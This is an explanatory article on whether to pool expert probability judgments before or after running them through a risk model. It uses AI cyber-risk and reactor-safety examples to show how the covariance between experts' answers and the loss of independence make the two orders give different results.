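# Pooling expert judgments before or after propagating them through a risk model

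## What does it mean to pool experts before or after running a risk model?

Opinion pooling combines several people's probability estimates into one. Meteorologists, epidemiologists and national security analysts do this because experts disagree and someone has to act on a single number. Pooling is harder when the experts estimate the inputs to a calculation rather than the final quantity. An analyst can then pool the inputs and run the calculation once, or run it separately for each expert and pool the results. The two methods usually give different answers, and researchers who model the risks of AI have proposed both.

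### Risk models and the people who fill them in

A risk model is a set of linked events or quantities from which an analyst calculates the probability or size of a harm. Each event or quantity is a node, and the final number, such as the probability of a catastrophe or an expected annual loss, is the output. The approach comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which are still standard techniques. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward through the events that could follow.

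Suppose, for example, that criminals want to hold a company's files to ransom. They have to get in through a flaw in a public-facing application (probability 0.5), run their own code (0.8), spread to the machines that matter (0.5) and encrypt the files (0.9). Each probability is conditional on success at the step before, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. If 20 groups each try five times a year, 18 of the 100 attempts succeed on average. If each successful attack does $200,000 of damage, the expected annual loss is $3.6 million.

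Those numbers are invented, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models with this structure in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The steps in an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. The team acknowledges that this is a first approximation, since real attackers sometimes partly succeed. When either of two independent techniques is enough to complete a step, the probability of completing it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so techniques that work 30 and 40 percent of the time give 58 percent together. The team represents each model as a Bayesian network, a directed graph in which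 each variable has probabilities conditional on its parents.

AI risk modelers ask experts for probabilities because they mostly lack records to check their models against. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk modelers worry about have not happened. Incident databases seldom record what part an AI system played, and benchmarks (standardized test tasks for AI systems) show whether a capability exists but not how often people will use it to do damage. Jackson and colleagues describe this reliance on experts as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations, and warn that too much of it moves the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

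Collecting expert judgments takes a lot of work. For their model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked the experts to suppose that a given benchmark task was the hardest one an AI system could solve and that the attackers had that system, and then to estimate the value of a node in the model. There were ten nodes and five tasks for each, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay in that range. The experts answered, discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again.

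The experts did not converge. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed one. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a world without useful AI, apparently because they ignored the baseline.

An exercise like this gives the analyst a grid with a row for each expert, a column for each node, and a number in every cell. To get one output from the grid, the analyst can either pool the experts' numbers and run the model once, or run the model for each expert and pool the results.

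### Averaging a single probability

There are two standard rules for averaging expert judgments. Both have a long literature, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) is an early critical survey of it with an annotated bibliography.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives and wᵢ is that expert's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example in which three weather models give probabilities of 10, 25 and 70 percent for a direct hurricane hit on Miami. With equal weights, the linear pool is (10 + 25 + 70)/3 = 35 percent.

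The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to one:

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

Here j is an outcome and c is the rescaling constant. For a yes-or-no event, a shorter way to get the same answer is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three hurricane forecasts become 0.111, 0.333 and 2.333. Their product is 0.0864, and its cube root is 0.442. Converting back to a probability gives 0.442/1.442, or about 31 percent.

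The difference between 35 and 31 is small, but it grows when one of the experts gives a very low probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert at 0.001 and another at 0.5, for which the logarithmic pool is about 0.03. Their linear pool is 0.25, about eight times as high, and it would hardly change if the first expert went from one in a thousand to one in a million. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts the logarithmic pool's greater sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage. But if one expert answers exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others answer, and the usual definition excludes such answers.

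Whether the linear or logarithmic pool is preferable depends partly on how much one cares about the difference between small probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each pool corresponds to a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the stated probability and the outcome. The linear pool corresponds to the quadratic rule, under which 0.01 and 0.001 are very similar forecasts, and the logarithmic pool to the logarithmic rule, under which they are quite different. The choice matters substantially for rare catastrophes, but neither pool is obviously better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that each fails some consistency requirement that the other meets, and no pooling rule has every property one might want.

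Many people skip both formulas and take the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, which is 25 percent for the hurricane. The median is easy to explain and one extreme answer cannot shift it far, but it is an informal method, and the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose three experts consider three possible causes of an accident, one of which must be right, and each expert gives 0.8 to a different cause and 0.1 to each of the other two. The median for every cause is then 0.1, so the three medians add up to 0.3.

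Experts often give a range instead of a single probability, so the analyst has to pool whole distributions. The linear pool is then a mixture of the experts' distributions, and an analyst who wants one number has to summarize it. For example, *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, pools eight experts' views of how well a security control works. It does this twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on experts who rate their own expertise highly. It then takes the mean and median of each pool and uses the lowest of the four values as a cautious estimate until observations come in.

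### Before or after

In node pooling, the analyst combines the experts' answers at each node into a single number, then runs the model once with those pooled numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for Bayesian networks, combining the experts' opinions on an uncertain quantity into one distribution and using it as an input to the network.

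In output pooling, the analyst runs the model separately for each expert, using that expert's answers in every node, and then pools the outputs, one per expert. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, drawing all the values for each simulation run from a single expert.

The choice arises wherever analysts break a question into parts. Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, ask whether to combine the experts' judgments before or after putting the parts back together.

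A small model shows the difference. A harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail. Two experts believe the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Expert 1 estimates a 0.9 probability of failure for each safeguard, and Expert 2 estimates 0.1 for each. Their judgments are combined in a linear pool with equal weights.

| | Safeguard A fails | Safeguard B fails | Both fail |
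|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Node pooling uses the experts' average failure probability for each safeguard, which is 0.5 for both. Since both experts consider the failures independent, the analyst multiplies the averages to get a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Output pooling averages the last column. Expert 1's answers imply a probability of harm of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and expert 2's imply 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the pooled probability is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, or 41 percent.

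The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from the order of the steps, which matters here because the expert who answers high at one node also answers high at the other. Neither expert believes anything close to 25 or 41 percent, since one expects the harm and the other thinks it very unlikely.

A third option is to pool the experts' complete joint distributions. A joint distribution gives a probability to every possible combination of outcomes. For two safeguards there are four combinations: both fail, only A fails, only B fails, and neither fails. Expert 1's answers imply probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 for these, and expert 2's imply 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Averaging the two experts' probabilities for each combination gives 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41. The analyst can then calculate any probability of interest from this pooled distribution.

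Much of the theory takes this form. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines an opinion pool as any function that turns the experts' joint distributions into another joint distribution. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) also presents the linear pool as a weighted sum of whole distributions. It credits the proposal to Stone in 1961 but notes that people generally attribute it to Laplace. In practice, even ten yes-or-no nodes have 1,024 combinations, and no expert will fill in that many probabilities, so the analyst has to derive them from the expert's answers about individual nodes and the structure of the model.

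In the example, pooling the joint distributions gives a 41 percent probability that both safeguards fail, the same as output pooling. With the linear pool, the two methods agree for every event, because averaging the experts and then adding up combinations gives the same result as adding first and then averaging. The methods can differ with the logarithmic pool, so the third option needs separate treatment.

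### When the output meets a threshold

Some uses of a risk model can tolerate fairly large errors in its output. A security team deciding which defense to pay for first needs the ranking of the options more than the dollar figures, and Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the options the same way.

When a risk estimate is compared with a fixed limit, the order of pooling can decide whether it passes. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets such a limit for aircraft, requiring that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues translate as one in 114,155 aircraft years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a comparable arrangement for AI, in which developers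 model the risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the outputs with limits fixed in advance. Suppose the limit for the two-safeguard harm were 30 percent. With the same experts and safeguards, a developer who pooled at the nodes would report 25 percent and pass, while one who pooled the outputs would report 41 percent and fail.

AI governance still makes little use of explicit probabilities. Jackson and colleagues reviewed companies' cyber thresholds and found few probabilities and many phrases like "meaningful" or "significant" uplift. They argue for probabilistic thresholds instead. California's SB 53 quantifies the harm, at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but not its likelihood. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact figures from their own risk modeling for decisions at this stage.

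Legal pressure to produce such figures is still growing. The code of practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't specify which methods qualify. A developer with two such experts could follow the code and report either 25 or 41 percent, depending on when it pooled their judgments.

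## Why do the two orders give different answers, and how large is the gap?

When a model multiplies two nodes and the analyst uses the linear pool, the gap between output pooling and node pooling is the covariance of the experts' answers at the two nodes. Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The analyst calculates it by multiplying each expert's difference from the average at the first node by the same expert's difference from the average at the second, then averaging these products over the experts with the same weights as the pool.

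In the two-safeguard example, the average estimate at each node is 0.5. Expert 1's estimate is 0.4 above the average at both nodes, and expert 2's is 0.4 below. The products of these deviations are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16. Their average, the covariance, is therefore 0.16, which equals the difference between 41 and 25 percent.

The proof is short. Suppose expert i has weight wᵢ and answers aᵢ at the first node and bᵢ at the second, and let A and B be the weighted averages. Multiplying out the brackets gives

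Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B) = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ − AB

The left side is the covariance. On the right, output pooling gives Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ and node pooling gives AB.

This covariance is between experts' answers, not between events. The identity holds whether or not the events are independent, including when the second probability is conditional on the first event, as in a chain of attack steps. Dependence between events is a separate problem, and if a model leaves it out, neither order of pooling will correct for the omission. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that more groups would probably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, and that their method doesn't measure this link.

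The covariance can also be negative. Suppose expert 1 gives safeguard A a 0.9 probability of failure and safeguard B a 0.1 probability, and expert 2 gives the reverse. Each expert's answers imply a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 probability that both fail, so output pooling gives 9 percent. The averages at the nodes are still 0.5, so node pooling gives 25 percent, as before. An analyst who saw only the averages could not tell this pair of experts from the original pair.

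A version of this problem arises in software safety systems that run two separately written programs and fail only if both programs do. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, explain that if some inputs are harder than others for any program, the two will fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates. Several experiments found this. If the teams use deliberately different methods, an input that is hard for one program may be easy for the other, and joint failures can then be rarer than the product. Whether anyone can achieve this in practice is unsettled.

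Here the inputs are the experts' answers. An expert who is pessimistic about AI in general will tend to give high answers at every node, which makes the covariance between nodes positive. But the covariance could be negative if each expert worries most about the safeguard they know best.

The gap also depends on how much the experts disagree. The covariance equals the correlation between the two sets of answers multiplied by their two standard deviations, so the gap is small when the experts nearly agree, even if their answers are strongly correlated. For two probabilities, the gap can't exceed 25 percentage points, which it reaches when half the experts answer 0 at both nodes and the other half answer 1 at both.

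### Longer chains

With more nodes, it is easier to work with ratios. Write each answer as the average at that node times (1 + d), where d is the expert's relative deviation. An expert who answers 0.9 where the average is 0.7 has d = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. For a chain of m multiplied nodes, the ratio of the two results is then

output pooling / node pooling = Σ wᵢ(1 + dᵢ₁)(1 + dᵢ₂)…(1 + dᵢₘ)

Multiplying this out gives 1, plus a term for every pair of nodes, plus terms for every group of three, four and so on. There are no terms for single nodes because the deviations at each node average to zero. The term for a pair is its relative covariance, meaning the covariance divided by the product of the two averages. If the deviations are small, the larger groups hardly matter and

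output pooling ≈ node pooling × (1 + the sum of the relative covariances of all pairs)

A chain of m nodes has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If one expert answers 0.9 at every node and another answers 0.5, each pair has a relative covariance of only about 0.08, but these covariances add up across all the pairs.

| Nodes | Pairs | Output pooling | Node pooling | Ratio |
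|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 53.0% | 49.0% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 35.9% | 24.0% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 27.4% | 11.8% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 17.5% | 2.8% | 6.2 |

With six nodes, the first expert's answers imply 0.9⁶, or 53.1 percent, and the second's imply 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. Output pooling averages these to get 27.4 percent, nearly all of it from the first expert. Node pooling gives 0.7⁶, or 11.8 percent. The pairwise approximation to output pooling gives 26.2 percent, close to the exact 27.4 percent. At ten nodes it gives 13.2 percent, compared with the exact 17.5 percent, because it omits groups of more than two nodes, which matter more as the number of nodes grows.

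Reliability engineers have used this kind of approximation for decades. *Uncertainty analysis of reactor safety systems with statistically correlated failure data* (1985) uses a second-order Taylor expansion to estimate the mean probability of the accident at the top of a fault tree. For a simple product, the second-order terms are the pairwise covariances.

In long chains, output pooling can easily give a much higher answer than node pooling, but it's harder for it to give a much lower one. If one expert is above average at all six nodes, all 15 pairs of nodes are positive. But the pairs can't all be negative, because among any three nodes an expert must be on the same side of the average at two. If the first expert answers 0.9 at three of the six nodes and 0.5 at the rest, and the second does the reverse, output pooling gives 9.1 percent, only 2.7 points below node pooling. When the first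 expert was higher throughout, output pooling was 15.6 points above node pooling.

Nodes with high probabilities contribute little to the ratio. If the average answer is 0.9, the standard deviation can't be more than a third of the average, because nobody can answer above 1. Numbers of attackers and amounts of damage have no such limit, which may be why the experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed more about them than about probabilities. An expert who expects more attackers and more damage per attack than the others do can greatly raise the pooled loss.

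The same problem arises when the nuclear industry estimates failure rates. Engineers usually estimate the failure rate of similar pumps in a plant from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is probably too low for the others. They call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. Because of it, multiplying the mean failure probabilities understates the mean probability that several pumps fail together, just as node pooling does when experts are consistently high or low.

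EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the American electricity industry's research institute, shows how fast the effect grows with the number of correlated failures and the uncertainty in their probabilities. It gives the largest share of a plant's total risk that can come from combinations of correlated failures before the mean risk rises by 10 percent. When the failure probabilities are uncertain by a factor of about 3, this share is about 18 percent for combinations of two failures and about 3 percent for combinations of three. When they are uncertain by a factor of 10, the share for two failures falls to about 2 percent.

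For whole plants, however, the effect is usually small. EPRI found that it raised the frequency of core damage by less than 10 percent in several sample models. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that many different kinds of accident contribute to the total, and that data from the plant itself reduce the number of components that share an estimate. But the effect can be significant for particular accidents, such as those that need several valves to rupture at once. Choi also warns that when analysts leave out combinations that look too rare to matter, they may leave out the wrong ones if they ignore the correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risks with its acceptance guidelines, so it wants plant operators to include the effect or justify neglecting it.

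AI risk models may be less protected than reactor models against a large gap between the two orders. A model of a single attack scenario multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage, so there are no unrelated accidents to dilute the covariance.

### When either failure is enough

The sign of the gap reverses if the failure of either safeguard is enough to cause the harm. The probability of harm is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − ab. Both orders give the same value for a + b, but the product is now subtracted, so the result from output pooling minus the result from node pooling equals the negative of the covariance.

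In the running example, expert 1's answers imply 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and expert 2's imply 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Output pooling averages these to 0.59, while node pooling gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The experts' answers are the same as before, but node pooling now gives the more alarming result.

Many models contain both kinds of gate, and the effects can partly cancel. Suppose an attacker has two separate routes with two steps each, and one expert gives every step a probability of 0.9 while the other gives 0.1. The first expert's probability that at least one route works is then 96.4 percent and the second's is 2.0 percent, so output pooling gives 49.2 percent. Node pooling gives 43.8 percent, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 16 for a single route. In a larger network it may be hard to guess which order will give the higher answer. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert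 Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) applied both orders to a 49-node model of how people find their way around airports. Node pooling gave 81 percent for effective wayfinding, and output pooling gave 75 percent.

For rare events, the order of pooling matters much more when both safeguards must fail than when either failure is enough. Suppose one expert gives each safeguard a failure probability of 0.01 and another gives each 0.001. If both must fail, output pooling gives a result 1.7 times as high as node pooling. If either failure is enough, the results differ by only about 0.2 percent, because the order affects only the product of the two failure probabilities, which is tiny compared with their sum.

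### When the two orders agree

The gap disappears if the experts disagree about only one node. In the ransomware example, they might all accept 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 for the later steps and dispute only the probability of getting in. Each expert's output is then their probability for that first step multiplied by 0.36, so averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result.

The two orders also agree when the output is linear in the disputed inputs. If an analyst adds up the expected losses from separate attacks and the experts estimate each loss directly, averaging the experts' totals gives the same result as adding up their average estimates, however correlated the estimates are. The same is true when attackers must choose one of two routes and the analyst fixes the share who take each. If the experts also dispute the shares, the model again multiplies disputed numbers and the two orders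 can give different answers.

For two multiplied nodes, it is enough that the experts' answers are uncorrelated. EPRI's guidance, which Choi quotes, uses a similar test: analysts may use the simple calculation if the dominant combinations of failures contain no correlated events. In longer chains, checking pairs isn't always enough. Suppose four experts give these answers for three nodes:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Product |
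|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Expert 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Expert 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.189 |

Output pooling gives 18.9 percent and node pooling gives 12.5 percent, even though no two columns of answers are correlated. The difference comes from the term for all three nodes together. That term would also be zero if the experts' answers at the three nodes were fully independent.

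### Medians and geometric means

Using medians instead of averages doesn't remove the gap, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for safeguard A, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for safeguard B. Both medians are 0.5, so node pooling gives 25 percent. The experts' products are 0.09, 0.45 and 0.05, and their median is 9 percent. If the answers for safeguard B were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 instead, node pooling would still give 25 percent, but the median product would be 45 percent.

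With medians, the two orders give the same answer when an odd number of experts rank in the same order at every node, because the middle expert at each node is then also the middle expert on the output. If the three experts gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for both safeguards, both orders would give 25 percent. With averages, pooling the inputs would still give 25 percent, but pooling the outputs would give 36 percent.

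With plain geometric means, the two orders always give the same answer for products, because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means. In the original example, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is √0.09 = 0.3 at each node, so node pooling gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. Output pooling takes the geometric mean of 0.81 and 0.01, which is also 9 percent.

These numbers don't follow the rules of probability. The experts' probabilities that safeguard A works are 0.1 and 0.9, and their geometric mean is also 0.3, so the pooled probabilities that it fails and that it works add up to 0.6 instead of 1. The risk estimate also depends on whether the analyst pools the probabilities of harm or of no harm. Pooling the probabilities of harm gave 9 percent. The probabilities of no harm are 0.19 and 0.99, and subtracting their geometric mean, 0.43, from 1 gives a 57 percent probability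 of harm.

The logarithmic pool avoids this contradiction by rescaling the geometric means so that they add up to one, but the two orders then disagree. The pool gives 0.5 for each safeguard, so node pooling yields 25 percent again, while pooling the experts' outputs of 0.81 and 0.01 yields 17 percent.

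## Why does averaging experts make independent events dependent?

In the two-safeguard example, both experts believe the failures are independent, but averaging their joint distributions makes the failures dependent. In the average, both safeguards fail with a probability of 0.41 and each fails alone with a probability of 0.09, so each safeguard has a 50 percent probability of failing overall. The probability that B fails is then 0.41/0.5 = 82 percent if A has failed, but only 0.09/0.5 = 18 percent if A has held.

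A pooling rule has independence preservation if events that every expert considers independent are also independent in the pool. The linear pool usually fails this test. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, work out when two equally weighted experts pass it. In their example, an aid agency consults two experts who agree that famine follows when drought and political instability coincide, and that the two are independent. If the experts' probabilities are d₁ and d₂ for drought and i₁ and i₂ for instability, the averaged distribution keeps the independence only if

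(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂) = 0

The experts must agree on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability. The left side is four times the covariance, which is the difference between the results of output pooling and node pooling.

### Not knowing which expert is right

The averaged distribution represents the beliefs of someone who thinks one of the two experts is right about both safeguards but has no idea which. Expert 1 gave A's failure a probability of 0.9 and expert 2 gave it 0.1, so the failure is nine times as likely if expert 1 is right. If A fails, then by Bayes' rule the probability that expert 1 is right rises from 50 to 90 percent. The probability that B fails is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, as before. It rises because A's failure is evidence that expert 1, who also expects B to fail, is right, and not because A's failure affects B.

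When failures are rare, a single one can be almost conclusive evidence of which expert is right. Suppose the pessimist gives each safeguard a 10 percent probability of failure and the optimist gives each 0.1 percent. The average is about 5 percent. Once A has failed, the pessimist is right with 99 percent probability, and B's failure probability rises from about 5 percent to 9.9 percent, close to the pessimist's figure.

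Simpson's paradox is a similar effect in statistics, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup of a population can vanish or reverse in the whole population. For example, shoe size may be unrelated to vocabulary among children of the same age, but across a whole school, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. In opinion pooling, the experts correspond to the age groups. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* traces the observation that averaging can mask a shared independence back to Yule in 1903.

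Averaging can even reverse a connection that both experts see. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, give an example with two events. For one person, learning that the first event has happened lowers the probability of the second from 40 to 33 percent. For the other person, it lowers it from 70 to 69 percent. But when their distributions are averaged, learning that the first event has happened raises the probability of the second from 55 to 59 percent. The second person considers the first event much more likely, so learning that it has happened gives more weight to that person's high probability for the second event. This outweighs the small drop in each person's own probability.

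### What happens to redundancy and to the diagram

Engineers add backup safeguards because a harm that needs several independent failures is much rarer than one that needs a single failure. Backups help less if the failures are dependent. The table extends the running example to more safeguards, all of which must fail for the harm to occur. Each expert gives every safeguard the same probability as before.

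| Safeguards | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Averaged joint distributions | Node pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.01% | 32.8% | 6.3% |

Under node pooling, the second safeguard lowers the probability of harm by 25 percentage points, compared with 9 in the averaged distribution. Here the average matches the experts' views, since both believe the second safeguard lowers the probability by 9 points, either from 90% to 81% or from 10% to 1%. A company that bought the second safeguard based on the node-pooled figure would expect almost three times the benefit that either expert does.

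The averaged distribution also no longer fits the experts' diagram. In a Bayesian network, leaving out the arrow between two nodes with no parents means that they are independent, so the average needs an arrow where both experts drew none. The dependence can be very small. In an example from *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, one expert gives two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The averaged probability of the second event is 0.55, which rises to 0.56 if the first event happens. But a diagram that matches a linear pool exactly will generally have an arrow between every pair of nodes. For ten yes-or-no nodes, this increases the number of probabilities required from 10, if the nodes were all independent, to 1,023.

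Chains of steps have this problem too. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, average two distributions over three variables. In each distribution, the first and third variables are independent given the second, but in the average they are not. In an attack model, success at the third step would then depend directly on the first step, even if every expert thought that only the second step mattered.

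An analyst can avoid most of the extra arrows by adding a single node that represents which expert is right, with arrows from it to all the other nodes. If the experts share a diagram, that diagram then holds for each value of the new node, and the dependence appears only when the analyst averages over the experts.

### Does it matter that the independence is lost?

The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed in the 1970s that groups average their members' probabilities, using weights based on the members' assessments of each other's expertise. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 to averaging with any weights. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, quote his reason, that "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". On this view, people use what they know about the subject to decide that two events are independent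 before they assign any probabilities. If everyone in the group knows that the events are independent, they should remain independent under the group's averaged probabilities.

Lehrer and Wagner replied with a proof that, under two other conditions, only a dictatorship preserves independence, and with an argument from horse racing that the loss seldom matters. Suppose a bettor gives horses a, b, c and d probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9, which are numbers from their proof. The probability that a or b wins is 2/3, and the probability that b or c wins is 1/3. These statements are both true only if b wins, and they are independent because b's probability, 2/9, equals 2/3 × 1/3. They are also independent for a bettor who swaps the probabilities of a and c. In the average of the two bettors, each statement has a probability of 1/2 and their product is 1/4, but b's probability is still 2/9,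 so the statements are no longer independent. Lehrer and Wagner call this failure "nothing to get excited about" because they doubt that either bettor had noticed the independence or would miss it.

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) make a similar point with an example of Wagner's. On a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. If someone else thinks the die is loaded in a way that happens to leave these events independent, it is hard to see why a compromise between the two opinions should keep them independent. Wagner (2011) returned to the question in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, as part of a debate about how people should respond to disagreement from someone equally competent.

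These examples are convincing against a rule that protects every shared independence, but they have little bearing on a fault tree. An engineer who treats two safeguards as independent usually does so on purpose, for example because they have separate power supplies or different designers. Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that a pooling method does nothing wrong when it loses an independence that is only a numerical artifact, but they object when it loses one that the experts intended and may have used to construct their probabilities. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that averaging can produce "puzzling anomalies" in repeated trials, where people assume independence in advance, and that it isn't always clear what to do instead.

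Jehle and Fitelson, who write about the same kind of disagreement as Wagner, give a reason to care from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box and leave a second box with a smaller sum. Players who take both boxes reason that the money is already there or not. Given any hypothesis about what caused what, their choice doesn't change the probability of the million. If such a player averages probabilities with a peer, this conditional independence can disappear. Jehle and Fitelson find it unacceptable that the player may then switch to taking one box, even though the two never disagreed about causes.

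### Betting at the average

Kyburg and Pittarelli also argue that a person who bets at averaged probabilities can expect to lose money. They are criticizing convex Bayesianism, which represents an unsure person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions and accepts every weighted average of those distributions too. Suppose a bettor believes that a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and that the tosses are independent. The probability of two heads is 0.01 at one end of the range and 0.25 at the other, which average to 0.13. The average probability of heads then tails is 0.17.

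An opponent now sells the bettor a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from the bettor, for $25.50, a ticket that pays $150 on heads then tails. Both prices are fair at the averaged probabilities. But if the coin's real probability of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

−250p² + 150p − 12.5

This is $10 when p is 0.3 and positive everywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Over many pairs of tosses, the bettor is almost sure to lose.

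The bettor breaks even if the coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.1 or 0.5, the two values averaged, and loses only if the true probability lies between them. With real experts, it often will. The loss also depends on the bettor continuing to quote the same odds, even though a long run of tosses would soon reveal the coin's bias. There is no such long run for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

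Keeping the flips independent doesn't protect the bettor either. Suppose two experts put the probability of heads at 0.1 and 0.5. The bettor averages these to 0.3 and multiplies, which gives 0.09 for two heads and 0.21 for heads then tails. An opponent can then buy a $100 ticket on two heads from the bettor for $9 and sell the bettor a $100 ticket on heads then tails for $21. The first expert would expect the bettor to lose $4, and the second would expect a loss of $12.

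Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, proves that if a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. No such alternative exists if they are a weighted average. Node pooling in the two-safeguard example gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, which no weighted average can do, because both experts give 0.09 to the case in which only A fails. Pettigrew limits the argument to probabilities that summarize what the members think. An analyst who wants the best estimate from the experts' combined knowledge may have reasons not to use a weighted average.

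Preserving the independence that everyone agrees on can also change another probability that everyone agrees on. In *Groupthink*, a company's board considers investing in an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other half gives the reverse. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent and calculates a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory succeeds. If the board averages each factory's chances to 1/2 and keeps the independence, that chance falls to 1/2.

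### Separate causes and shared evidence

Part of the disagreement arises because "independent" has two meanings. It can mean that two mechanisms are causally separate, so that neither failure causes the other and nothing causes both. It can also mean that learning about one failure gives no reason to change the estimate for the other. Tosses of a coin are causally separate, but someone who doesn't know the coin's bias still learns about the next toss from the last one. Similarly, an analyst who doesn't know which expert to believe can accept that the safeguards are causally separate and still treat A's failure as evidence that B is more likely to fail.

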